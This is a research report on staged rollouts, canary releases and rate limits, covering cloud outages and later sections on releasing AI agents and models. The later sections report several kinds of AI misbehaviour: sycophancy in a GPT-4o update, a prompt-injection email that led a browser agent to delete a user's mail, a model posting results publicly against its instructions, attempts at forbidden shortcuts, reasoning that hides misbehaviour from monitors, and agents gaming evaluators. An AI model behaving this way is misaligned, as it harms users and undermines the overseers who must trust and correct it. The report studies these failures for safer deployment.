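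### Work split across accounts

A cap on each account does not limit the total. AWS applies its EC2 limits separately to each account in each region, so a script that can use five accounts has five buckets. With k buckets, the most that can happen in time t is

k × (b + r·t)

With the figures from the earlier example, five accounts could take 500 wrong actions in two hours and lose $25,000, five times the tolerable amount. This can happen without anyone trying to evade the limit, for example when a program runs on five machines and each keeps its own count, or when a group of AI agents divides up a job. Financial firms make the same mistake. FINRA lists firms that failed to add up a customer's messages across different connections and trading venues, and Knight had limits for some trading groups but no automatic limit for the firm as a whole.

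The most reliable way to enforce a limit is to count actions in the system they affect. For example, Cloudflare's address database could count every address withdrawal, whoever requested it. But all requests then depend on one counter, so its designers must decide whether to allow or block them if it breaks. Blocking them (failing closed) suits deletions, which can usually wait.

An operator without a shared counter can divide the allowance among the accounts. If each of the five accounts gets a bucket of 2 and a refill rate of 9 an hour, the total over two hours is 5 × (2 + 18), or 100 actions, as intended. But a busy account will reach its limit while the other accounts' allowances go unused.

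## How well the controls have worked where they were adopted

No published study appears to have assigned these controls at random, for example by giving canaries to half of a company's services and comparing the outages that followed. Most of the evidence comes from companies' accounts of their own systems. These accounts contain useful numbers, but they usually count what a control stopped rather than how many outages it prevented.

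### Why the effect is hard to measure

When a canary stops a release, nobody finds out what it would have done to all users. It might have caused a major outage, a slow page that an engineer would have fixed within the hour, or nothing at all if the alarm was false. Companies rarely publish these near misses, but they do publish accounts of large failures because customers demand them. The public record therefore has many cases in which a control was missing or failed and few in which it worked. Gandalf reports that Azure's system caught nearly every bad release, but even that result depends on Microsoft's own judgement of which releases were bad.

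Companies that adopt the controls also tend to have better monitoring and more engineers, which would reduce their outages even without the controls. They often add the controls after a period of unusually many outages, and outages tend to become less frequent after such a period anyway. If a company averages two major outages a year and they occur independently, it will have one or none in 41% of years even if it changes nothing. A year with few outages after Cloudflare's repairs would therefore be weak evidence that the repairs worked.

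A large company could test canaries in a randomized trial. Suppose it has 400 services that average one serious outage every four years each. It gives canaries to 200 of them, chosen at random, and to the other 200 a year later. If canaries halve the number of outages, the first group should have about 25 that year and the second about 50, a gap that chance alone would produce less than once in 100 trials. With only 40 services in total, the expected numbers would be 2.5 and 5, too few to tell whether canaries helped. Even the larger trial would provide little evidence about the very largest outages, since a single one can do more damage than all the rest combined.

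Such a trial would not have to leave anyone unprotected for long, because companies extend these controls gradually anyway. Meta and CloudKitchens both did so over many months, but neither describes choosing the order at random.

### What the adopters report

The most quoted estimate comes from the navigation app Waze, which estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users notice. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich, who worked at Waze, and Chamley, who worked at Google Cloud, reports the estimate but gives no method, period or number of incidents. The article promotes Spinnaker, which Google helped to build, and Waze was still testing the pipeline it describes. The size of the estimate is plausible. Code releases triggered 37% of the outages in Google's sample of postmortems, so if Waze's incidents had similar triggers,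 canary releases would have to prevent about two thirds of the incidents caused by code releases to prevent a quarter of all incidents.

Davidovich and Chamley also suggest that a team test its canary by releasing a version with a deliberate fault, which the canary should fail, and then a version identical to the current one, which it should pass. Repeating these tests many times shows how often the canary misses a fault and how often it raises a false alarm, but the miss rate applies only to the kinds of fault the team planted.

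CloudKitchens, the restaurant-order company, reports that bad releases triggered well over 75% of its outages before it had canaries, and that finding and reversing one by hand could take more than an hour. Dauginis and Chen report that the first version of its canary system prevented several dozen bugs a month in critical services. Engineers then spent several months improving the system, and in the third quarter of 2025 it blocked more than 1,100 bad releases. That was 82% more than in the previous quarter, while the number of canary releases grew by only 28%, so the number of bad releases caught per canary release rose by about 42%.

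That rise could reflect better detection, worse code or more false alarms. To track false alarms, CloudKitchens has staff label a random sample of releases by hand and a language model label the rest, but it has not published the rates. It also has not published how many outages it had after adopting canaries. That count would be the most direct evidence of whether they helped, since releases used to cause three quarters of its outages. CloudKitchens doesn't sell its system, so it has one less motive to exaggerate.

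Dauginis and Chen also describe failures the system missed. When engineers accidentally deleted an endpoint, the address at which a service accepts one type of request, the canary had no measurements from the new version to compare with the old. In other outages, an incompatible data format change made the canary's servers look healthier than the rest, because only they could read the new data. CloudKitchens now also tracks whole operations across services to detect failures outside the program that changed.

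Meta's evidence shows more clearly what would have happened without the control. Its last check before releasing a configuration change is a trial in a single data centre region. The trial takes about ten minutes, while a program looks for errors and crashes in the main apps, unusual response sizes, and sharp drops in revenue or in activity such as likes and comments. Meta sets these measurements to detect only catastrophes. One engineer shortened a timeout too far, which broke logins throughout the test region, and the system blocked the change. Without the check, the same setting would have reached every region within seconds, and logins would almost certainly have failed everywhere. Meta says the check prevented at least half a dozen major outages in about two years.

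At the start of 2024, however, only about 5% of Meta's configuration changes went through this check, and a few months later just over 15% did. Two outages that year were serious enough to reach the press, and both came from changes that had skipped it. They are weak evidence that the check works, because if 95% of changes skip a check that does nothing, two outages chosen at random will both come from skipped changes about 90% of the time. The share of changes checked is also a poor measure of the share of risk covered, because a couple of automated systems made most of the skipped changes. Meta doesn't expect to reach 100%, since some changes, such as those that steer traffic away from overloaded servers, can't wait ten minutes.

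Staged rollouts have also helped Meta repair faults that got through. Each change reaches particular regions at particular times, so when a fault appears briefly in one region and later everywhere, a Meta tool called Venn can search the records for changes that followed the same path. Matching one stage typically narrows hundreds of candidate changes to between 10 and 20, and matching two narrows them to between one and five. Meta says this has sped up dozens of investigations.

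Meta already had extensive controls when it was still called Facebook. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* describes four layers: automatic validators, code review, tests in an isolated environment for changes to the main products, and a canary. Serious configuration failures still occurred, and Xu and colleagues cite a Facebook finding that 42% of the errors behind them were obvious mistakes such as typos. Validators should catch these most easily, so either nobody had written a validator for them or the changes had gone around the layers. The figure doesn't show how many typos the layers stopped. More validators of the same kind would probably have helped less with the other 58% of errors, which were less obvious.

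Surveys cover more companies but provide less evidence about any one control. The best known is by DORA, a research programme at Google, which asks people who work on software how often their teams release and what share of releases cause a failure that needs urgent repair. The same person usually reports both the practices and the results, and someone who is proud of the process may remember fewer failures. Teams that use canaries may also count failures differently. If a release causes a fault for 1% of users and is automatically reversed within five minutes, one team may record a failure and another a success. The failure rate also gives the same weight to a fault that reached 1% of users as to one that reached everyone, although the main purpose of a staged rollout is to reduce the share of users affected.

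### The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026

Microsoft's outage in November 2026 began with a change that had passed every stage. Most users of Exchange Online, the email service in Microsoft 365, lost access to their mailboxes for almost a day. Microsoft (2026) traces the failure to a latent fault on its gateway servers, which route user connections to the right service.

A fix written specially for these servers introduced the fault, and Microsoft began releasing it in July. Charles Lamanna, the executive responsible, said the fix "went through safe deployment" and took several weeks to reach every server, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). It then ran worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble.

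The defect involved contention for a lock, which makes tasks take turns using shared data. A server with more processor cores runs more tasks at once, so more of them can be waiting for the same lock, and under enough load the queue grows faster than it clears. Microsoft's load tests had used different traffic and mostly weaker machines with fewer cores. This fault was worse on newer hardware, although testing on weaker machines is usually the cautious choice because a program that copes there should cope on better ones.

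On 12 November, three conditions coincided. At 01:07 UTC, a routing problem in the eastern United States caused Microsoft Teams to switch its traffic to the gateway that Exchange Online used, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. Nearly 14% of gateway capacity was also out of service. Lamanna at first blamed an unrelated problem from the day before, but according to the final report, the cause was Microsoft installing the latest version of the service, which was another gradual release. Demand in North America then reached its daily peak, and the gateway began to fail at 16:20 UTC. Microsoft says the three conditions together were within normal limits and would have done no harm without the defect.

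The automatic systems that normally protect users then spread the failure. When a server stopped responding, they sent its traffic to the others, which overloaded in turn. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the North American servers were unresponsive. If all the traffic had stayed in the region, each remaining server would have faced about five times its usual load. The systems then moved traffic to other regions, which began to fail too. Safeguards that isolate parts of the gateway from one another should have contained the damage, but another fault kept them from working, according to Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage*.

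A longer bake time would probably not have helped. The change had already run through more than 60 weekday peaks, far more than any schedule described earlier includes, without meeting the combination of conditions that exposed the fault. As an invented example, suppose Teams traffic moves to the shared gateway on one working day in 50, and this much capacity is missing on one day in 10. If the two are independent, they coincide on one working day in 500, or about once every two years. By the 3/p rule, operators who wanted a 95% chance of seeing the fault would have to wait 1,500 working days, or nearly six years.

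It would have been safer for engineers to create the conditions deliberately, by sending extra traffic to a few of the newest servers until each carried, say, twice its normal peak load. This would have put real users' requests at risk, but only on a handful of servers that engineers were watching. The test would also have needed the right mix of traffic, since the Teams connections changed the pattern of the load as well as its size.

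A capacity floor would not have helped either. With 86% of its servers running, Microsoft had enough capacity by its own calculations, which would have been correct without the defect. A limit on traffic moving between regions would have been more useful, because it works even when the cause is unknown. North American users would still have lost their email, but users elsewhere might have kept theirs.

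The age of the change also made it hard to reverse. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that Microsoft's normal rollback tools could not quickly undo a defect from months earlier, so engineers wrote an update that restored the old code. Each server had to be taken out of service, restarted, updated, restarted again and returned to service (El Cronista, 2026). At first, waiting traffic overwhelmed the servers that came back, and they failed again. The reversal had reached only part of the fleet by 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the failure began. The impact ended at 16:10 UTC that day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

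One protection did work. Microsoft runs two gateway systems with different designs, so a defect in one is unlikely to exist in the other. Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive moved to the second gateway and recovered earlier, but Exchange Online could not move. Running two designs costs more than running one, and a service benefits only if it can use both.

Microsoft's planned repairs would mostly limit the damage from the next unknown fault. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) lists smaller failure zones, separate pools of gateway capacity and a change in how Teams traffic responds to a failure. Microsoft is also working on load shedding, in which an overloaded server refuses some requests so that it can answer the rest. IBTimes UK describes a memo that quotes Lamanna as saying the failed component had had roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures.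 Those years gave Microsoft little warning of a failure this large and may have made the component seem safer than it was.

### When the release system itself fails

The stages ran as planned in the November outage, but in at least one earlier Microsoft outage they did not. TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week* quotes Microsoft's explanation that a change normally passes through five rings over several days, starting with a test ring that has no customer data, then a ring with only Microsoft's own users, and then customers. In the earlier outage, a latent fault made the release system misread a deployment's instructions and send the change to all the rings at once.

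An operator can guard against this with a separate program that counts how many machines have the new version. If a stage should cover 1% of machines and 3% have the change, the program stops the rollout. It must get its count from the machines themselves, because the release system's own records would be wrong in the same way as the release. Where a change reaches every machine within seconds, the count comes too late, so each machine also needs to reject a version not yet due for its group.

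### Which faults the stages catch

These cases and the arithmetic in earlier sections are enough to sort faults roughly by how likely a staged rollout with a canary is to catch them.

| Kind of fault | Would the stages catch it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate crash | Usually, within minutes | Validation and trial loads, which spare the first users as well |
| Slow leak | Only if the bake time is long or operators watch the trend | Tests that run old and new versions for days |
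| Fault that depends on load | Rarely, before the full release | Extra load on a few servers of every type, and load shedding |
| Fault in a shared dependency | Often not, because the control group suffers too | A canary that fills a whole region, with its own databases |
| Error that no measurement records | No | Checks on whole operations, comparisons of totals, and customers' complaints |

Most published successes involve faults in the first row. CloudKitchens reports that its early system mainly caught slow or failing requests, crashes and programs that ran out of memory, and Meta's login failure was obvious at once. A company can therefore stop a thousand releases in a quarter and still be exposed to the faults behind its worst outages. To check whether it is exposed, it can sort its past year's serious incidents into these rows. If most are in the first row, too many changes are skipping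 the stages. If most are in the lower rows, adding or lengthening stages will help little.

An operator's choices can move a fault from one row to another. Microsoft's load-dependent fault might have caused an immediate crash in a test on newer hardware. Meta's regional check makes some faults in shared systems visible, because each region is mostly self-contained and the others keep working normally. Meta's measurements of revenue and activity can also reveal large errors that nobody wrote a specific check for. A pricing mistake that changes revenue by 0.1% would still pass, because Meta tolerates small movements to avoid false alarms.

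### Whether staged changes fail less badly

A change does less harm if it fails during a stage. Meta's login fault affected one region out of more than 20, and Meta could send that region's users elsewhere. If a change fails after the last stage, the share of users exposed is the same as if there had been no stages, because everyone has the change by then. Engineers also no longer suspect it of causing the problem.

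The table compares four failures. They are well documented, but they are not a representative sample, since companies seldom publish reports on small failures.

| Failure | How the change went out | Time from release to failure | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Everywhere at once | None | 25 minutes |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Code in stages, policy data everywhere at once | Two weeks for the code | Under an hour in most regions, up to 2 hours 40 minutes in one |
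| Microsoft's administrator-rights service, December 2025 | In stages | A weekend | Up to 10.5 hours |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | In stages | More than three months | 23 hours 50 minutes |

The change that failed immediately caused the shortest of these outages, and the one that had been in place longest caused the longest, but the two in between do not follow that order. The extremes differ partly because an engineer who has just made a change knows what to reverse. After three months, thousands of changes may be possible causes, and a tool like Venn cannot help because the failure is unrelated to the order in which regions received the change. Google's engineers avoided most of this difficulty because their two-week-old code had a built-in switch to turn it off.

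Microsoft might have ended its outage much sooner with a similar switch for the July change. But a company that keeps every switch for years ends up with thousands of combinations that nobody tests, and Knight Capital's losses began when it reused an old switch. A sensible compromise is to keep the switch for a fixed period, such as a year, for changes to software that everything else depends on, and to test it regularly during that time.

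The November outage also shows that a staged change can cause as much harm as an unstaged one. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports disruption in more than 70 countries, including cancelled operations in British hospitals, and cites an Anderson Economic Group estimate of about $7 billion in losses. Such estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how much work people could do without email or catch up on later. CrowdStrike's July 2024 update, which skipped the stages, caused harm on a similar scale. Stages reduce the number of faults that reach everyone, but they don't limit the harm from those that still do.

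Staged rollouts also prolong any problem that only a new release can fix. IBTimes UK cites a memo by Jason Henderson, the president of the Microsoft division that runs Exchange Online, about a separate incident in which an urgent fix took five to six days to reach every server. He has set a target of one hour from detecting a security problem to safely deploying the fix worldwide. If engineers could write and test the fix in 20 minutes, there would be time for two 20-minute stages. A canary that short can reveal a crash, but it would have missed the July defect.

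## Releasing a new AI agent or model in stages

A canary release monitored only for crashes will not catch a new version of an AI agent that runs smoothly but issues the wrong refunds. Staged rollouts still suit agents, but operators have to reconsider what to release gradually and which measurements should stop a release.

### What can go out gradually

An agent's behaviour depends on its model, its operators' instructions, the tools it can call, and its memory of earlier work. A change to the instructions, tools or memory can make the agent act differently even when the model stays the same.

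| Part that changes | How the change spreads | What a rollback leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Operators send it a growing share of traffic | Little, if enough machines still run the old model |
| Instructions | Like any configuration change, possibly everywhere within seconds | Little, if operators kept the earlier text |
| Tools | As soon as the agent can call them | Payments, messages and deletions already made |
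| Memory | User by user, as the agent works | Everything the new version wrote |

Memory is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose a new version of an online shop's customer-service agent wrongly notes that certain customers qualify for free returns. After a rollback, the old version reads the same notes and keeps granting the returns. If the system labels each note with the version that wrote it, operators can hide the faulty notes when they withdraw the new version.

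Operators can limit a trial by users, tasks, tools or environment. The shop could first replay last month's enquiries on a test copy with simulated tools, then let employees use the new version, then let it answer delivery questions for 1% of customers. The new version could next handle refunds for the same 1%, and then serve more customers. Widening one thing at a time makes it easier to tell what caused a fault. Each customer should stay on one version, because otherwise the agent's memory of that customer would mix the work of both versions.

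### What to measure

Tool errors are the simplest to measure because programs already record them. Operators should count them per task as well as per call. If the old version makes 4 calls per task and 2% of them fail, it averages 0.08 errors per task. A new version that makes 10 calls per task with a 1% failure rate is more reliable per call but averages 0.10 errors per task.

To identify actions outside the task, someone has to read a sample of the agent's logs, or a second model has to read all of them, and decide whether the user's request covered what the agent did. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent safety, recommends basing release decisions on such process measures as well as on results. Its examples include how often the agent breaks a constraint, how complete its logs are, and how often attacks on it succeed. Incomplete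 logs should count against a release, since reviewers can't judge actions they can't see.

Reversals by users, such as restoring a file the agent deleted or reopening an enquiry it closed, measure harm more directly but arrive late. If most customers take several days to dispute a wrong refund, few reversals will appear during a two-day stage for either version. Small differences also take many tasks to detect. If the old version's reversal rate is 2% and the new one's is 3%, a trial needs about 3,800 tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% false-alarm rate. Complaints are later and rarer still, but they can reveal harm that nobody thought to measure.

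Operators should look at each kind of harm separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from workplace tests with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Even with instructions on when to ask for approval, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, caused an unintended outcome in 3.0% of tests, compared with 8.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate was 4.3% for unauthorised transactions and zero for destructive actions, so an operator who saw only the average might give the model payment tools too early.

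### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The update had passed a trial with real users, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by having the model write answers, scoring them with several "reward signals", and adjusting the model towards higher-scoring answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, what the model remembered about a user made the sycophancy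 worse.

Before the release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions. It also did well in an A/B test with a small number of users, which measured their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how much they used the model. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The company gave the good results more weight than the testers' doubts and released the model.

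The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. The model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, engineers changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began returning users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Operators of other models could plan for the same two steps, a fast change of instructions followed by a slower return to the earlier version.

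The ratings were misleading because people often like being agreed with. OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It had also trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by thumbs-up ratings, so the trial was unlikely to reveal problems caused by training on those ratings. CrowdStrike's validator failed in a similar way in 2024, when it checked rules against the same faulty definition they were based on.

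A slower rollout would have limited the exposure. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so a stage at 1% would have reached at most 5 million. But a longer trial with the same measurements might still have ended in approval, since the ratings were good. Someone also needed to read the model's responses and have the authority to stop the release.

In response, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement and the A/B test looks good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional "alpha" stage for users who want to give direct feedback. It also said it would announce small updates, because it had considered this one too minor to mention. Relying on experts' impressions will sometimes block a good release.

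### When harm is rare

OpenAI's staff noticed the sycophancy within days because it affected many conversations. An agent that does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks is much harder to catch. By the 3/p rule used earlier for canaries, a trial needs about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such act, which takes 30 days at 1,000 tasks a day.

| Length of trial | Tasks | Chance of at least one harmful act |
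|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 week | 7,000 | 50% |
| 2 weeks | 14,000 | 75% |
| 30 days | 30,000 | 95% |

A week-long trial therefore has, at best, an even chance of catching the harmful behavior. If the agent then does a million tasks a day, it will commit about 100 harmful acts on its first full day.

If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful acts, the trial takes 60 days. A single harmful act doesn't show that the new version is worse than the old one. To detect a doubling in the rate of harmful acts from 1 in 10,000 tasks to 2 in 10,000, with the same 80% chance and 5% false-alarm rate as before, a trial needs about 235,000 tasks on each version. At 1,000 tasks a day for each version, that takes nearly eight months, and the developer will probably have released another model by then.

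Replaying past tasks is faster. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI simulated its use on more than 54,000 tasks from employees' work in Codex, the company's coding agent, and had the results labelled for misbehaviour. If none of 54,000 typical tasks had shown a particular fault, its rate would probably be below 1 in 18,000. Some of Astra's runs were flagged, but on matched tasks they received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than Sol's. OpenAI says the simulation is a better guide to how the model will behave inside the company than outside it, where the tasks differ.

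Part of the fall in flags could also be because Astra's misbehaviour is harder to detect. OpenAI identified misbehaviour from the reasoning that the model writes out as it works, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. This evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so the effect on ordinary tasks may be small.

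Deliberately difficult tests provoke harmful behavior more often, so fewer runs are needed to observe it. If a scenario provokes a fault once in 100 runs, 300 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In one such test, OpenAI gave models very hard security problems and planted a forbidden shortcut. Sol, one of the models, made a substantial attempt at the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere. Such tests can show that one version is safer than another in a given situation, but they don't estimate how often either will do harm in ordinary use.

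Operators can also count near misses, such as actions that the agent's permissions block. Suppose an agent makes 50 blocked attempts for every harmful act that gets through. If it causes harm once in 10,000 tasks, it will make a blocked attempt about once in 200 tasks, and a trial of 600 tasks, which takes less than a day, will probably reveal one. This works only if blocked attempts and real harm rise together, which operators can check against past incidents.

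### Anthropic's browser agent

Anthropic staged the release of an agent that can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms in a user's web browser. The main danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email so that the agent follows them instead of the user's. In one test, the agent read an email made to look like it came from a security team and deleted the user's messages without asking.

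Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes the first stage of a browser agent's release, which began in August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to the company's Max plan. Anthropic blocked the agent from financial sites and some other categories of site, and looked for testers whose work was not safety-critical or sensitive. The company said it needed a live trial because internal tests can't reproduce everything people do online and attackers keep inventing new methods.

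Anthropic had also tried 123 attacks, covering 29 scenarios, on the agent while it worked without asking for approval. The new safeguards cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 23.6% to 11.2%. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such agents was a good idea without complete protection. But users in the trial normally had to approve risky actions, so they were less exposed than the tests suggest.

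In November 2025 Anthropic opened the agent to all Max subscribers. It now tested the agent with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each setting. With improved safeguards, the attacker's success rate was 1.4% against Anthropic's newest model, Opus 4.5. Anthropic said a rate of about 1% was still a meaningful risk.

The agent became available on every paid plan in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, no attack in the pilot's original test set succeeded against three newer models, so the company replaced that set with stronger attacks from professional testers. With its latest safeguards, none of the new attacks succeeded against three of its models, and 0.3% succeeded against a fourth, Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios.

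In the stronger test, the new attacks had a success rate of 16.7% against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards available in November 2025, about 12 times the rate published when Anthropic widened access. The test conditions were not identical, but the gap is large enough to show that a low score depends on the attacks tested as much as on the agent. A threshold such as "widen access when fewer than 1% of attacks succeed" is therefore a poor guide to safety unless the attacks keep getting harder.

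Wider access can also increase total harm even when an agent has become much safer for each user. Suppose, for illustration, that each user meets one serious attack a month. At a success rate of 11.2%, 1,000 trial users would suffer 112 successful attacks a month. At 0.3%, a million users would suffer 3,000. Anthropic also widened access and autonomy together. The agent now approves its own actions by default when a safety program judges them safe. If successful attacks rise, the company may find it hard to tell which change was responsible. None of its three accounts reports how many real attacks users met during the trial, which would be the best evidence of whether the company was ready to expand.

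### OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra in stages by function as well as by user. The company rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools and access it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections.

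Inside the company, a new version had to pass tests of whether it stayed within its instructions before anyone could use it. Its use was then restricted for a period before it was used more widely as a coding agent. Public release began on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era"* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations received Astra first, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow "in the coming days". About a week after the launch, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* described the model as available to developers and in OpenAI's main work products. Access for large organisations was off by default, and their administrators could restrict the model to approved websites and applications.

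The most advanced cybersecurity functions were released more slowly, first to a small group of testers, with access for more defenders to follow. OpenAI took a similar approach in November with GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised in finding and exploiting security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model went to a small group of vetted customers, with wider access due over the following weeks. Staging by function gives most customers the ordinary features while limiting the riskiest ones to people the company has checked. This depends on the model refusing restricted requests from everyone else. In tests with prompts designed to get round refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also uses separate programs that look for misuse.

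A first stage of a few days can reveal common faults but not harm that occurs once in 10,000 tasks, unless the first customers run a very large number of tasks. *Path to Astra* doesn't say what results among the first users would have stopped the wider release, and a reviewer should ask for those criteria in advance. To catch rarer faults, OpenAI relies on monitoring that continues after everyone has the model. Programs check Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and stop activity that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then review the action and continue, but a task started by a developer's software ends. OpenAI expects these checks to interrupt some legitimate work, particularly long tasks.

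Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that in late September OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. Behavioural faults had not blocked the GPT-4o update 17 months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November.

### A pause inside OpenAI

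In 2026 some OpenAI staff began using a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and the company paused access before any customer was involved. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model kept trying where earlier models would have given up, and it sometimes behaved in ways that the release tests had not captured. In one case it published results on a public website, despite instructions to post them only in an internal channel.

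Engineers then turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks. They also built a monitor that follows a whole session, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to an outcome nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and the company judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. By 20 July, several weeks after access resumed, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards. This evidence is encouraging but limited. OpenAI published no counts, and the replayed tasks came from the same failures that had prompted the safeguards, so they are a weak test of how well the safeguards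 would catch a new kind of failure. The weeks of renewed use are a fairer test, though OpenAI could see only the evasions its monitoring detected.

Critics of gradual release object that it uses the public as testers. In Fortune (2025), Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, warned that harmful behaviour may reach the real world before developers have fully dealt with it. The GPT-4o update, weeks later, was a mild example. Starting with an internal stage partly answers the objection, since the first people exposed work for the company and know what they are testing. But employees don't bring the range of problems that the public does.

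### Agents that update themselves

Some agents change their own instructions, memory or tools in response to past work. No engineer starts these changes, so they can go live without any trial. Such an agent might also change the form of its answers in a way that raises its score from an automatic evaluator without improving its work. Qi and colleagues list such agents as an open problem.

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a sequence of checks for each update:

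1. Freeze the proposed update so that nothing can change it during testing.
2. Test it on new tasks that played no part in creating it, alongside the current version.
3. Require a worthwhile improvement on at least one goal chosen in advance.
4. Require that no protected ability falls by more than a set amount below a fixed reference version.
5. Reject it if it breaks any mandatory rule, such as a limit on permissions, however well it scores.
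6. Try it as a small canary before making it permanent.

The fixed reference in the fourth step prevents a slow decline. If each update may be 2 points worse than the one before, ten updates can add up to a 20-point drop without any of them failing. If each update is compared with a fixed reference instead, the total loss can't exceed 2 points. When operators need a new reference, Lonkar requires a separate comparison between the old and new ones and keeps a running total of the allowed losses.

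The evidence requirements are heavy. Lonkar's method uses Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that limits how far an average is likely to be from its true value without assuming much about the data. For scores between 0 and 1, the difference between two versions lies between −1 and 1. The number of tasks needed to estimate it to within t, with 95% confidence in one direction, is

n = 2 × ln(20) / t²

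A margin of 0.05 takes about 2,400 tasks. The method also measures how far the automatic evaluator departs from a more trusted one, such as a panel of people. That discrepancy can range from −2 to 2, so the same margin takes four times as many tasks, about 9,600. An agent that proposed daily updates would need fresh samples for each one. Methods that account for how much the scores actually vary would usually need fewer tasks, but people would still have to judge many answers.

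Lonkar tested the statistics in a simplified simulation and didn't run the procedure on a real agent. The paper states this plainly.

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested staged updates on simulated robots. Each new version of a robot's skill had to pass compatibility checks, a test in isolation, and a "shadow" trial before it took control, and monitoring continued afterwards. They ran six rounds of updates with 15 random variations. When new versions replaced old ones directly, the robots completed 72.9% of their tasks, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. With the stages, the robots completed 67.4% of their tasks and no activation was unsafe.

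The shadow trial revealed 40% of the harmful updates, which the isolated test had missed. That supports running several kinds of stage, since a second isolated test would probably have missed them too. Rollback worked in 79.8% of the cases where behaviour drifted after activation, and failing in about one in five is a poor rate for a machine that can hurt someone. The clean safety record also rests on few trials. If the experiment contained 90 updates, one for each round and variation, zero failures would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. The researchers designed both the faulty updates and the checks, so the checks were more likely to succeed than they would be against unexpected faults.

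A third proposal, by the same researchers, deals with certification. A robot's safety certificate may refer to a digital fingerprint of its software, and an ordinary canary release changes that fingerprint. *ICAN-DEPLOY* (Qin, Boukhers and colleagues, 2026) computes the fingerprint from the names of the robot's skills but not their version numbers, so updating a skill doesn't change it. The fingerprint stayed the same through 100 canary releases on a simulated robot arm. This shows that the record-keeping works, but not that the updated robot is as safe as the one that earned the certificate, as an inspector who sees an unchanged fingerprint might wrongly assume. The safety evidence would have to come from trials of each version.

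None of the three papers reports a trial with a deployed agent and real users. It makes sense to test, limit and monitor the updates an agent makes to itself, but nobody has yet shown how well this works on agents that handle payments, files or email.

### Where agents differ from ordinary software

A flattering answer or an unwanted refund counts as a success in a log that records only crashes and errors. Reviewers can find these failures by reading a random sample of tasks. If each task takes three minutes, reviewing 200 a day takes 10 hours and gives a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 1 task in 100 within two days. Programs can check every task at lower cost, and comparing their results with the reviewers' shows how often the programs are wrong.

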